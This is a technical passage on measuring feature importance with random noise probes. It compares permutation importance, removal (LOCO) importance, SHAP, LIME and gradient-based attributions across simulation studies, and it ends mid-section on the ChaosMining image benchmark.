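In an extreme case from *Feature Importance*, a chapter on the method, a support vector machine was trained to predict a random outcome from 50 columns of noise in 200 rows. Its average error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on new data, slightly worse than the 0.78 from always predicting zero. Shuffling the column that scored highest on the training data multiplied the error by 1.21 on that data and by 1.04 on new data.

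### How far a single score can stray

A ratio of 1.04 is not exactly 1, and a probe's estimated score almost never is exactly zero. For a given model and set of held-out rows, the probe's original order is just one more random order. The score s and the K shuffled scores are therefore independent draws from the same distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores across shuffles, the probe's importance has a standard deviation of

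σ √(1 + 1/K).

With one shuffle this is 1.41σ, and with ten it is 1.05σ. It never falls below σ, because the original order is a single draw no matter how many times the analyst shuffles. Only more held-out rows can reduce it further, because they make σ smaller.

This makes σ a useful yardstick. Scikit-learn fits a linear model to the diabetes data, shuffles each column 30 times, and lists only the features whose average importance is more than twice σ. If the scores are roughly normal, an independent probe would make the list about 2.5% of the time. Dividing σ by √30, as for the standard error of an average, would let in about 36% of probes. Four of the ten features pass when the score is the share of variance explained. The weakest of the four is sex, with an importance of 0.056 and a σ of 0.023, which drops off the list when the score is the average percentage error.

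Negative scores are therefore routine. HWR Berlin's *Variable Importance in Random Forests* reports that a noise column and the passenger ID both had negative permutation scores in Loecher's Titanic forest, although impurity importance ranked them above ticket class. A positive score doesn't show that a feature matters, either. In *A computationally fast variable importance test for random forests for high-dimensional data*, Janitza, Celik and Boulesteix (2015) shuffled the outcomes of five genetic datasets to make every column irrelevant, and repeated this 500 times. The out-of-bag scores were lopsided, with many columns slightly below zero and a few far above it, especially in runs with only 100 columns.

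They suspect that the trees' overlapping training rows are responsible. Trees trained on much the same rows pick up the same accidental patterns, so a column that happens to fit those patterns scores well in many trees. When they instead split the data in half, trained a forest on each half and scored it on the other, the scores were symmetric around zero. They use this symmetry to build a cut-off without any probes. The negative scores must be due to chance, so their mirror image shows how high an irrelevant column can score. The method needs a dataset with many irrelevant columns, since otherwise there are too few negative scores to mirror.

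*Machine Learning to Predict Spectral Anisotropy in Valence-to-Core X-ray Emission Spectroscopy* (2026) divides every feature's permutation importance by that of a random noise probe, so that a value of 1 means "no more predictive than noise". This ratio is unstable because the scores come from test data, where the probe's importance scatters around an expected value of zero. If a real feature scores 0.10, the ratio is 10 when the probe scores 0.01, 50 when it scores 0.002, and −10 when it scores −0.01. Comparing the feature's score with the spread of several probes' scores would avoid dividing by a number so close to zero.

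### Training rows and held-out rows on the Titanic

The argument for an expected score of zero does not hold on training data. The model could exploit the probe's original order during training, so that order has an advantage over any shuffled one.

For example, when scikit-learn's developers shuffled each column ten times for the Titanic forest, the two probes ranked significantly higher on the training passengers than on the held-out ones, where both scored close to zero. The forest classified every training passenger correctly, so shuffling could not raise its accuracy and no column could score below zero. A column scored above zero if even one shuffle changed one prediction.

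Since only the rows differ, the gap between the two scores comes from patterns that the forest found in the training rows and that don't recur in others. Any pattern the forest finds in a probe is of this kind, so a probe's gap is direct evidence that the forest overfitted to it. Both probes scored lower in the developers' second forest, whose larger leaves kept it from memorising individual passengers.

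*A Generalized Variable Importance Metric and Estimator for Black Box Machine Learning* (2022) finds the same bias in simulated regressions with a growing number of irrelevant predictors. When models overfitted, importance computed from the training error was wrong, particularly for the irrelevant predictors.

A real feature can also show a gap between its training and held-out importance. In *PFI*, Dankers trained a boosted tree model on four features that all affected the outcome. The importance ratios ran from 1 to 2.4 on held-out data and from 1.1 to 4 on training data, even though the model was well tuned. In a deliberately overfitted version, the training ratios covered a much wider range, while the held-out ratios hardly changed. The features ranked in the same order in every case. Part of the gap comes from using ratios, because the training ratio divides by the training error, which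 is very small in an overfitted model. If shuffling raises the error by 0.3, the ratio is 4 when the original error is 0.1 but 1.3 when it is 1.0.

In the rental example, lowering the random column's rank probably required changing both the method and the rows, because neither change was enough on its own in other tests. Impurity importance still ranked noise too high on unseen rows in the simulations by Li and colleagues, and permutation importance ranked noise too high on training rows in the Titanic forest.

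*Feature Importance* does not settle whether an analyst should use training or held-out rows. Its case for training data is that the support vector machine had learned to rely on the noise column, and that the held-out score hides this. That is true, but the training score is a poor measure of reliance because it depends on both how far the predictions move and how well the model fitted the data in its original order. The chapter's own evidence for reliance is a plot of the model's average prediction at each value of the column, which does not require outcomes. For an analyst with a probe, the best choice is to compute both scores and look at the difference between them.

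### Retraining without the column

The gap shows that a model has overfitted to the probe, but not how much worse this makes its predictions on new cases. Removal importance measures that by training a second model without the probe. It is often called LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out".

1. Train a model f on all the columns and compute its error on held-out data.
2. Delete column j, train a new model f_(−j) with the same settings, and compute its error on held-out data.
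3. Subtract the first error from the second.

For n held-out rows and a measure of error L, *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the formula

LOCO_j = (1/n) Σ [L(f_(−j)(x_i without column j), y_i) − L(f(x_i), y_i)].

Removal importance requires training 101 models for a dataset with 100 columns, while permutation importance requires one. Parr and colleagues would still make removal the default if computing power were unlimited, because they regard it as a kind of "ground truth". *Feature Importance* argues instead that retraining produces a different model, which can't show what matters to the model under study. These views address different questions, since deciding whether to collect a column next year requires the retrained model, while auditing a model already in use requires the original.

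With the best possible predictors, no column would have a negative removal score. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that, under squared error, the score is then the average variance left in the best prediction once all the other columns are known. This variance can't be negative, and it is zero for a probe.

Fitted models don't meet this ideal. A model trained with the probe usually fits some chance pattern involving it, which adds error on new rows. The model retrained without the probe avoids that error, so the score is usually negative, as it was in both rental models and the linear example.

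A single negative score is still weak evidence, because retraining adds randomness. Parr and colleagues gave every forest the same random seed so that any change in performance would be due to the missing column. A shared seed can keep the bootstrap samples the same, but removing a column still changes which candidate features the trees draw at their splits, so averaging over several seeds is safer.

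A probe's removal score can also be positive for reasons other than chance. Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero removal score implies an association with the outcome only if the models with and without the feature are both the best possible. Their result for permutation importance does not require this condition.

### Noise that improves predictions

*Getting Better from Worse* (Mentch and Zhou, 2020) examines models that are not the best possible. It starts with bagging, which works like a random forest except that every split can use any of the features. Augmented bagging, as the paper calls it, adds columns of noise to the data before bagging as usual. These columns can be filled with fresh random numbers when predicting a new case.

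Mentch and Zhou's main simulation has 100 training rows and five mildly correlated signal features, each with a coefficient of 1. They added between 1 and 250 noise columns, measured the error on 1,000 new rows, and repeated each setting 500 times. They also varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance that the five features explain divided by the variance of the noise in the outcome.

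| Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance explained by the signal | Effect of adding independent noise columns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | Error keeps falling; beats the best random forest from about 25 columns |
| 0.05 | 5% | Similar, but smaller |
| 0.09 | 8% | Error levels off at about 50 columns, without matching the best forest |
| 0.14 | 12% | Error falls until about 50 columns, then rises |
| 0.42 and above | 30% or more | Error rises |

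When the signal was very weak, bagging on the five signal features and dozens of useless ones predicted better than the best random forest, which was trained on those five alone with the number of candidate features per split that worked best.

They also tried noise columns correlated with the signals. Each such column N copies part of a randomly chosen signal feature X and fills up the rest with fresh noise Z:

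N = rX + √(1 − r²) Z.

The column carries no information about the outcome beyond what X provides. These columns helped over a wider range of ratios than independent columns did. At a ratio of 0.09, columns with r = 0.7 beat the best forest, unlike independent columns. At the two highest ratios, 1.22 and 2.07, all columns except those with r = 0.99 did substantial harm.

Mentch and Zhou added increasing amounts of noise to the outcome in 14 real datasets, and augmented bagging overtook ordinary bagging in 12 of them. The other two datasets had the most features, 468 and 1,142, many of which may already have been noise. The comparison somewhat favours augmented bagging, because Mentch and Zhou tuned the number of noise columns and their correlation for each dataset, and ordinary bagging has neither setting.

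### Why useless columns can help

The noise columns act as regularization, which means they keep the model from fitting its training data too closely. Mentch and Zhou explain this with an average of many small linear models, each built by adding one feature at a time. If the features are uncorrelated, a feature's coefficient in any one model is its ordinary least-squares estimate if the model includes it and zero otherwise. Its coefficient in the average is therefore that estimate multiplied by the share of models that include it. Some models select a noise column by chance instead of the feature, which lowers that share and shrinks the coefficient towards zero.

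Whether shrinking helps depends on the strength of the signal. An estimate with a standard error of 0.1, as in the linear example, has an expected squared error of 0.01. Halving the estimate cuts the part due to chance to 0.0025 but adds the square of half the true coefficient. If the true coefficient is 0.1, that adds 0.0025, and the total falls to 0.005. If the true coefficient is 1, it adds 0.25, and the total rises to about 25 times its original value. This fits the simulations, where independent noise columns helped when the signal was weak and hurt when it was strong.

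For linear regression the link is exact. Mentch and Zhou cite a theorem by Kobak and colleagues about adding q noise columns, each with variance λ/q, and taking the least-squares solution with the smallest coefficients. As q grows, the real features' coefficients approach those of ridge regression with penalty λ. Ridge regression is a standard method that penalises large coefficients. There is no such theorem for bagged trees, and Mentch and Zhou offer the linear results as motivation.

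### Testing the noise for importance

If noise columns improve a model, a test based on how much worse the model gets without them will flag them as important. Mentch and Zhou checked how often this happens with a test that Williamson and colleagues had recently proposed. They trained one ensemble of 500 trees on 500 rows containing the five signals and the noise columns, and a second on the same rows without the noise columns. They measured each ensemble's error on a separate set of 1,000 new rows and tested whether the second ensemble's error was significantly higher. At a 5% level, the test should flag a useless group of columns as important about 5% of the time.

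In another version, the second ensemble received substitute noise columns instead of none, as two earlier papers on testing forests had recommended.

| Noise columns under test | What the second ensemble received | How often the test declared them important |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the signals | Nothing | Up to nearly 30%, with a weak signal and many columns |
| Correlated with the signals | Nothing | Above 5% even with stronger signals, rising with the number of columns |
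| Either kind | Fresh noise of the same kind | About 5% |
| Correlated (r = 0.7) | Independent noise | Very often, except with the weakest signals |
| Independent | Correlated noise | Rarely, except with the weakest signals |

Mentch and Zhou warn against treating the rates as typical, since they depend on the data and the power of the test. The high rates also come from testing many columns as a group. A single probe adds little regularization, so that effect is unlikely to make its removal score significantly positive.

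The rejection is correct, because the columns did improve this learner's predictions, but it doesn't show that they carry information about the outcome. *xplainfi* (2026) makes the same point about this family of scores in general. It says they measure how much prediction relies on a feature under a particular intervention, such as shuffling or refitting, and are not equivalent to measures of statistical dependence.

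Permutation importance would give a different and equally correct answer for the same ensemble. The independent noise columns help only through their presence during training, so shuffling them on held-out data leaves the expected error unchanged. Their expected permutation importance is therefore zero even when their removal importance is positive. An analyst who finds that a group of probes has a positive removal score and a permutation score near zero has reason to suspect that the model needs more regularization. Stronger regularization, such as larger leaves or fewer candidate features per split, may then lower the removal score.

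### Replacing the column instead of dropping it

Mentch and Zhou suggest that researchers usually want to know whether a feature is "essential" rather than important, meaning that it improves the model more than a random substitute would. Replacing the column tests this because both ensembles have the same number of columns and similar regularization. The remedy worked when the substitutes came from the same distribution as the tested columns, with the rejection rate staying near 5% at every signal strength for both independent and correlated noise.

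With real features, the analyst doesn't know that distribution. The obvious substitute is a shuffled copy, but shuffling makes it independent of the other features. When the column under test is useless but correlated with a signal, this gives the case in the fourth row of the table, where the test did worst. False positives became more frequent as the number of columns grew, and the increase was faster with strong signals, so cleaner data made the problem worse. The remedy does work for an independent probe, because a shuffled copy is then the right substitute. For real features, Mentch and Zhou see some promise in knockoffs, which are built to keep the original's correlations with the other columns.

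## Shapley values and LIME

SHAP and LIME measure how far each feature moves a single prediction. Unlike permutation and removal importance, they don't compare predictions with outcomes, so a probe gets credit whenever the model's output responds to it, even if the response makes the prediction worse.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In SHAP, the players are the model's n features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one case and the model's average prediction. If v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known, the Shapley value of feature i is

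φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference on the right is the change in expected output when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The SHAP value of a feature is therefore the change it produces when the features are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

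The usual choice for v(S) is the interventional average described earlier, with the features in S held at the case's values x_S:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*. Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it is the right way to drop a feature. A later section covers the conditional alternative.

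Suppose a tree predicts survival on the Titanic. It gives every woman a 0.75 chance and splits the men on a random probe, giving them 0.25 if their value is high and 0.15 if it is low. Half of the passengers are women, and half of each sex has a high probe value, so the average prediction is 0.475. For a man with a high value, introducing the probe first raises the expected output from 0.475 to 0.500, while introducing it after his sex raises it from 0.20 to 0.25. The probe's SHAP value is the average of these two increases, 0.0375.

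| Passenger | Prediction | Credit to sex | Credit to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, high probe value | 0.25 | −0.2625 | 0.0375 |
| Man, low probe value | 0.15 | −0.2875 | −0.0375 |
| Woman, high probe value | 0.75 | 0.2625 | 0.0125 |
| Woman, low probe value | 0.75 | 0.2875 | −0.0125 |

The two credits in each row add up to the difference between the prediction and 0.475. The probe gets credit even for women, although the tree never uses it for them, because in one order the probe enters first, when the passenger could still be a man. The effect is small here, but *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) cites classifiers for which exact SHAP scores rank a feature with no influence on a prediction above the features that influence it most.

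### From single predictions to a ranking

To get one score per feature for a whole dataset of N rows, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values:

I_j = (1/N) Σ |φ_j(x_i)|.

The absolute values are necessary because the four signed credits in the table add up to zero for both sex and the probe, so the two features would otherwise tie. The credits cancel because SHAP measures each contribution from the average prediction. The mean absolute values are 0.275 for sex and 0.025 for the probe.

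But absolute values can't cancel, so the probe's score grows whenever the probe moves the output in either direction. The probe would score zero only if the tree didn't use it. Unlike with permutation importance, scoring on held-out rows doesn't change this, because SHAP doesn't use the outcomes. The tree gives a new passenger the same prediction, with the same credits, as a training passenger with the same values.

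The probe's share of the total is 8% by mean absolute SHAP and would be 1.6% by impurity importance, for the reason about units given earlier.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for n features involves 2^n sets of features, or more than half a million sets for 19 features. TreeSHAP finds the exact values quickly for tree models. For other models, KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of sets and background rows, so its scores vary somewhat with the sample.

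### LIME

LIME replaces the model with a simpler one that is accurate near a single case:

1. Generate random variations of the case and record the model's prediction for each.
2. Give more weight to the variations that are closer to the case.
3. Fit a linear model to the predictions with these weights, and use its coefficients as the importance scores.

LIME's random variations add an error that has nothing to do with how the model was trained. If the model is linear, LIME fits it perfectly and gives a feature the model ignores a coefficient of zero. Any other model has curves or steps that a straight line misses. In a finite sample, an ignored feature will be slightly correlated with the part the line misses, so it gets a small coefficient. The probe in the earlier linear regression got its coefficient of 0.1 in a similar way. Using more variations reduces this error, but a new set still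 gives different scores. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) notes that LIME can explain the same case differently from one run to the next, and that SHAP is more stable but can also vary.

### Three noise features in a boosted model

The most direct test of how much SHAP importance goes to noise comes from Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*. They generated data from a tree with three splits, so they knew which features mattered:

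- X1, X2 and X3 are random decimals between 0 and 1 with no effect on the outcome.
- X4 is a random decimal with a quarter of its values missing.
- X5 is a random decimal rounded to one digit.
- X6 is a coin flip.

When X6 is 0, the average outcome is 2 if X4 is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. When X6 is 1, the average is 4 if X5 is above 0.5 and 3 otherwise. Dunn and colleagues added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 to the outcome. A perfect model could explain only about 57% of the variance at the lower noise level and 25% at the higher one.

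They trained three kinds of model on between 100 and 5,000 points, using a quarter of the points for tuning, and repeated this 2,000 times. CART is an ordinary decision tree, pruned to remove splits that improve the fit too little. Optimal Trees also produces a single tree but optimises all its splits together. XGBoost is a boosting package. The table shows each feature's average share of the importance at 5,000 points. The Optimal Trees results were nearly the same as CART's.

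| Feature | CART, low noise | XGBoost's own score, low noise | SHAP on XGBoost, low noise | CART, high noise | XGBoost's own score, high noise | SHAP on XGBoost, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each noise feature | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.066 | 0.0004 | 0.032 | 0.106 |
| X4 | 0.101 | 0.019 | 0.141 | 0.102 | 0.044 | 0.145 |
| X5 | 0.106 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.115 |
| X6 | 0.793 | 0.919 | 0.526 | 0.790 | 0.807 | 0.421 |

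The three noise features together received 20% of the SHAP importance at low noise and 32% at high noise. At high noise, each scored almost as high as X5. The SHAP scores changed little as the training set grew. Dunn and colleagues conclude that XGBoost is ineffective for selecting features, with or without SHAP, and that people should be cautious about using either to understand a model.

The results may not count against SHAP. All three authors worked at Interpretable AI, which sells software for Optimal Trees. That alone wouldn't explain the results, since CART isn't their product and did almost as well. But the design suits single trees, because the data come from a tree with three splits, which a pruned tree can copy exactly. Boosting keeps adding trees to fit the remaining error, which is only noise once it has found those three splits. The number of trees, the size of each correction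 and the size of the leaves all limit how much of that noise a boosted model fits, but Dunn and colleagues tuned only the depth. They say that tuning other settings made no difference, but don't give the figures.

The true shares used for all comparisons, 0.8 for X6 and 0.1 each for X4 and X5, are in impurity units. Applying SHAP to the true function gives 0.68 for X6, 0.15 for X4 and 0.16 for X5. With the noise features left out, the SHAP shares at low noise are 0.65, 0.18 and 0.17, so SHAP described the real features fairly accurately. The difference in units also explains much of the gap between SHAP and XGBoost's own score. At low noise, a noise feature's SHAP score was 12.5% of X6's. Squaring that ratio gives 1.6%, not far from the 1.0% by XGBoost's own score. At high noise, the squared SHAP ratio is 6.4%, and the ratio by XGBoost's score is 4.0%. The two scores seem to reflect roughly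 the same use of noise by the model.

A change of units doesn't affect the order of the features, though, so it can't explain why the noise features came so close to X5. These figures are also averages over 2,000 datasets. An analyst has only one dataset, and in a single dataset one of the three noise features must often have outranked X5.

The biggest gap in the experiment is that Dunn and colleagues computed SHAP values only for XGBoost, so the comparison changes both the model and the importance method. To show that SHAP was at fault, they would have had to apply it to the pruned trees and find that it still assigned importance to noise. They also don't report prediction errors for this experiment, though they do for their second, which used randomly generated trees with three relevant features out of seven. XGBoost again gave more importance to irrelevant features than CART did, but it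 was more accurate, at 98.9% against 98.1% with 1,000 points, so a model can give noise a noticeable share of the importance and still predict better than one that gives it less.

### Zero scores for features the model ignores

Meulemeester and colleagues ran the missing check two years later. They trained a small decision tree with three splits on artificial data with five features. The tree used only three of the features, so the other two could not affect any prediction. They then explained its predictions with SHAP, LIME and their own method, CounterShapley.

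CounterShapley applies the Shapley formula to the difference between a case and a counterfactual, a similar case that the model classifies differently. Features that are the same in both cases get no credit. In one example, a bank's model rejects a credit card applicant who is 20 and earns $1,200 but would accept the same person at 28 earning $4,000. The two changes together raise the model's score from 0.20 to 0.95, and CounterShapley credits 53% of the increase to salary and 47% to age.

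The next experiment used a random forest trained on three informative features and three random ones. The table shows how often each feature received a nonzero score.

| Model and feature | SHAP | LIME | CounterShapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree, three features it uses | 100% | 100% | 20% to 44% |
| Small tree, two features it ignores | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forest, three informative features | 100% | 100% | 31% to 84% |
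| Forest, three random features | 100% | 100% | 3% to 7% |

SHAP gave the ignored features a score of exactly zero in every explanation. It would also have given X1 a score of zero in any of Dunn and colleagues' pruned trees that never split on X1. Noise therefore had SHAP importance in their boosted models because those models used it. LIME never gave a score of zero, even to features that the tree ignored. The ignored features' scores were low compared with the others, as expected from sampling error, but an analyst who saw only LIME's scores couldn't tell an ignored feature from one with a slight influence.

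The forest used its random features, which Meulemeester and colleagues give as the reason for those features' nonzero SHAP scores. All three methods gave higher scores to the informative features than to the random ones. CounterShapley has a narrower purpose and gave many zeros because a counterfactual usually changes only a few features. It also gave a zero to the third informative feature in 69% of the explanations, so a zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. The nonzero scores for random features may matter more, because between 7% and 15% of the explanations included a change to at least one of these features. In a credit card decision, such an explanation would include a random value among the changes an applicant needed to make.

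### Features with many distinct values

Random forests tend to split on columns with many distinct values, and SHAP values show some of the same bias. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, attributed this to computing the SHAP values on training rows. Li and colleagues found in simulations that the bias grew with tree depth. Both suggested using out-of-bag rows. In a 2022 workshop paper, Baudeu, Wright and Loecher examined whether SHAP favours high-entropy features, whose values are spread over many levels.

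Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, repeated the simulations of Strobl and colleagues, in which either no feature or only the two-category feature affects the outcome. SHAP inflated the scores of noise features with many values, but less than impurity importance did. One reason for the difference is that a forest's SHAP value is the average of its trees' SHAP values. The effects of chance splits therefore partly cancel before absolute values are taken, whereas their contributions to impurity importance can't cancel. The cancellation is weaker for training rows, because all the trees trained on a row have fitted the same noise in its outcome.

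Loecher's remedy checks whether a feature's contributions recur in a second model:

1. Split the data into two parts and train a forest on each.
2. For the rows in one part, compute the SHAP values twice, once with the forest that was trained on those rows and once with the other forest.
3. For each feature, regress the SHAP values from the other forest on those from the forest trained on the rows, and multiply the latter by the slope.

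Two forests trained on different rows learn the same pattern from a relevant feature but different accidental patterns from a probe. In a simulation with 240 rows, one forest's SHAP values explained 91% of the variance in the other's for the relevant feature, and 5% or less for each of the four noise features. Multiplying by the slope therefore shrinks the scores of noise features towards zero and leaves those of relevant features largely intact.

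On the Titanic data, Loecher's forest used age, sex, ticket class and the passenger ID. For passenger 42, the ID made the second-largest contribution to the prediction, and ticket class made the smallest. After shrinking, the ID's contribution was tiny. The shrunken values give a more sensible account of who survived, but they understate the forest's use of the ID. Loecher accepts this and writes that the bias is "a true effect" for anyone who wants to understand the model.

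The remedy works best on deep trees. Loecher tested it on Li and colleagues' design with 50 features, as did Zhu and colleagues. The table again shows the probability that a relevant feature outranks a noise feature.

| Score | Loecher: leaves of 1 row | Zhu: leaves of 5 to 20 rows |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP on out-of-bag rows | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunk SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Lower end of Zhu and colleagues' intervals | | 0.83 |
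| Permutation importance | 0.65 | |
| Impurity importance | 0.10 | |

With larger leaves, plain SHAP did much better and shrinking no longer helped. Leaf size may not be the only reason, because Zhu and colleagues computed SHAP values for test rows, while Loecher's plain SHAP scores came from rows that most of the trees had been trained on. Zhu and colleagues also averaged only five repetitions, compared with Loecher's 100, so the small differences in their column may be due to chance.

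Their own method adds a few imaginary rows with unknown outcomes (two in these experiments) to the leaves of the trees and calculates the range of SHAP values that could result. A feature's score is the average of the smallest absolute value in each of its ranges. Two extra rows can greatly change the prediction of a leaf with five rows but hardly affect one with 500. The method therefore lowers the scores of features whose importance comes from small leaves, and it doesn't require a second forest.

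Other evidence suggests the bias isn't always strong enough to affect the ranking. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), whose comparisons include TreeSHAP, describes simulations in which only the feature with the fewest values mattered. Impurity importance was the only method that failed to identify it.

Dunn and colleagues likewise report that SHAP was unaffected by the number of values. Their third experiment repeated the second with four of the features rounded to 2, 4, 10 and 20 values, and the total share of SHAP importance assigned to irrelevant features stayed about the same. But that total doesn't show how the importance was divided among them. The first experiment hints at a bias toward features with more distinct values. X4 and X5 have real effects of almost the same size, yet at high noise X4 scored 0.145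 and X5 only 0.115. X4 has thousands of distinct values and X5 has about ten, so X4 probably received more credit for noise on top of its real effect.

A different remedy is to use the outcomes when scoring features. Loecher mentions SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2020. It uses the Shapley formula to divide up the model's reduction in error instead of its output. In the earlier linear example, including the probe raises the held-out error by 0.01 whether or not x is already included, so the probe's expected SAGE score is −0.01, compared with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.08. Loecher didn't pursue SAGE far, partly because the published code was very slow.

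### Noisy labels and unstable rankings

Two studies from 2025 examine how noise in the data as a whole affects SHAP. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated 24 datasets with two features each. In half of the datasets, the outcome depended on only one feature, X1. They flipped none, a quarter or half of the labels and trained decision trees at most two levels deep on 1,000 rows. They then compared six ways of explaining the predictions.

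LIME and a similar method overestimated the importance of the irrelevant feature, and Ayad and colleagues advise against using either on datasets with irrelevant features. LIME also gave nonzero scores to features that Meulemeester and colleagues' tree ignored. Tree Interpreter, which follows a case down the tree and credits each split's feature with the change in the average outcome, was the method most affected by noise. When only X1 mattered, Tree Interpreter and the three versions of SHAP had the most variable scores.

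The trees themselves probably caused much of that variation. Flipping half of the labels makes the outcome random, so X1 becomes as irrelevant as X2, and a tree that still splits picks one of them by chance. In the four datasets of this kind, X2's share of the tree's own impurity importance was 61%, 100%, 31% and 51%. In the other eight datasets where only X1 mattered, it was never above 3%. Ayad and colleagues also rescaled each pair of scores to add up to one, which hides how little either feature may have affected the predictions. SHAP scores that accurately describe such trees would be expected to vary.

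Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the results in *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025), where a neural network trained on a million rows explained more than 99% of the variance on new data. The simulated data had 12 relevant features and seven irrelevant ones. The SHAP rankings changed a lot across ten repetitions, each with a new dataset, and KernelSHAP disagreed with a version of SHAP designed for neural networks. Giesecke and colleagues conclude that SHAP is highly sensitive to noise and question its usefulness for ranking features.

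They criticize the ranking as a whole and don't claim that the seven irrelevant features scored high. The networks were very accurate, and the importance measure Giesecke and colleagues propose ranked the features consistently on them, so the instability more likely came from estimating the SHAP values than from the models. Ayad and colleagues found that their three versions of SHAP gave very similar results, but two features give only four sets to evaluate, compared with 524,288 for 19 features. An analyst who sees a probe's rank fluctuate under KernelSHAP should therefore increase the number of samples before retraining the model.

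The proposed measure, also called AICO, replaces a feature's value in each held-out row with a reference value, such as the feature's average, and records how much worse the prediction gets. The score is the median over all rows, and a significance test checks whether predictions get worse in more than half of them. Because the calculation includes the outcomes, a probe doesn't score higher just by changing the model's output. In the linear example, replacing the probe with its average would make the prediction worse in about 48% of held-out rows and better in the rest, so the probe's median score would be slightly negative.

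In the simulated regressions, the test detected all 12 relevant features in every repetition and never selected an irrelevant one. Giesecke and colleagues say the same of a classification version, but their results for it include four false discoveries in 70 tests at the 1% level, where fewer than one would be expected. Some of the four may have come from the same dataset, which would make them weaker evidence against the test.

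## Gradient-based attribution in neural networks

A neural network uses every input from the start, whereas a tree uses a probe only if it splits on that probe. Each unit in the network's first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, with weights that start as small random numbers. Before training, the output therefore depends on a standardised probe about as much as on any real feature.

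Training reduces this dependence, because a probe that moves the output at random adds to the error. But it rarely falls to zero, because the network tends towards whatever chance pattern in the probe best fits the training rows, as in the linear regression with a coefficient of 0.1.

If a network has more inputs than training rows, part of its random initial weights remains after training. Each step of plain gradient descent changes a hidden unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training rows. With 1,000 rows and 2,048 inputs, at least 1,048 independent directions in the input space are at right angles to every row, so the weights along those directions never change. These leftover weights don't affect the output for the training rows, but they do affect it for new rows. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, gradually removes them.

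These leftovers may be small in practice. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) compared the slopes of image classifiers before and after training on four benchmarks. The slopes were at least ten times as large after training and uncorrelated with the earlier ones. But most pixels carry some information about the image, so a pure noise input might behave differently.

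### Four ways to score an input

In the formulas below, F(u) is the network's output for a row u, u_j is the value of input j, and b is a baseline row, often all zeros. The last column gives the probe's score in an example where the true function is x² and the network has learned x² + 0.1z, with a baseline of zero.

| Method | Score for input j | Probe's score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | ∂F(u)/∂u_j | 0.1 |
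| Integrated Gradients | (u_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(u − b))/∂u_j dα | 0.1z |
| DeepLift | (u_j − b_j) m_j | 0.1z |
| Feature ablation | F(u) − F(u with u_j set to b_j) | 0.1z |

DeepLift replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input, both measured from a baseline. Suppose a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. If its input rises from −1 at the baseline to 3, its output rises from 0 to 3, so DeepLift uses 3/4, where a gradient would use the slope of 1. To compute the multiplier m_j, DeepLift multiplies these ratios and the weights along each path from input j to the output, then sums the products over all paths.

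All four methods give zero to an input whose first-layer weights are zero. Saliency, Integrated Gradients and ablation also give zero if the weights are nonzero but their effects always cancel later in the network. DeepLift may not, because its ratios depend on how the network computes its output.

A saliency of zero is weak evidence that the network ignores an input. For example, the slope of x² is zero at x = 0, even though x determines all of the output except the noise.

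The methods can also rank the probe in this example differently in a single row. If x and z are standard normal, the probe has a higher saliency than x only when x is within 0.05 of zero, which happens in 4% of rows. Integrated Gradients and ablation rank the probe above x whenever 0.1|z| is greater than x², which happens in about 20% of rows. With 100 such probes, these two methods rank at least one above x in about 40% of rows, while saliency still does so in only 4%. Averaging absolute scores over many rows puts x clearly first by every method.

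### ChaosMining

Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *ChaosMining*, compared these four methods on data where they knew which inputs mattered. They wrote 15 formulas and mixed the inputs of each with irrelevant ones, drawing all of them from a standard normal distribution. The default dataset had 10,000 rows and 100 irrelevant inputs, and the default network had three layers of 100 units. They changed one setting at a time and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. If k inputs determine the outcome, a ranking's precision is the share of those k that appear in its top k.

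Predictions improved with fewer noise inputs, less noise in the outcome, more data and deeper networks. Wider layers made them worse, possibly because the extra units memorised noise. The precision of all four methods rose and fell with the network's accuracy, which suggests that many of the failures came from the network. But Shi and colleagues didn't check this directly, for instance by redrawing the noise inputs and recording how much the predictions changed.

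Saliency had the highest precision in almost every setting. Its rankings for single rows also agreed best with its ranking for the whole dataset. This fits the example above, where multiplying by the input's value makes a probe's score vary from row to row.

For the image version, they pasted a 32-by-32-pixel picture into a 224-by-224 background and trained eight kinds of network to classify the picture. The background was either random noise or a photograph of flowers, and the picture was either in the centre or at a random position. To score a method, they took as many of its top-ranked pixels as the picture contains, drew the smallest rectangle around them, and divided the overlap of the rectangle and the picture by their combined area. The table shows the results for a convolutional network, DenseNet121, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and relates them to one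 another. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10%.

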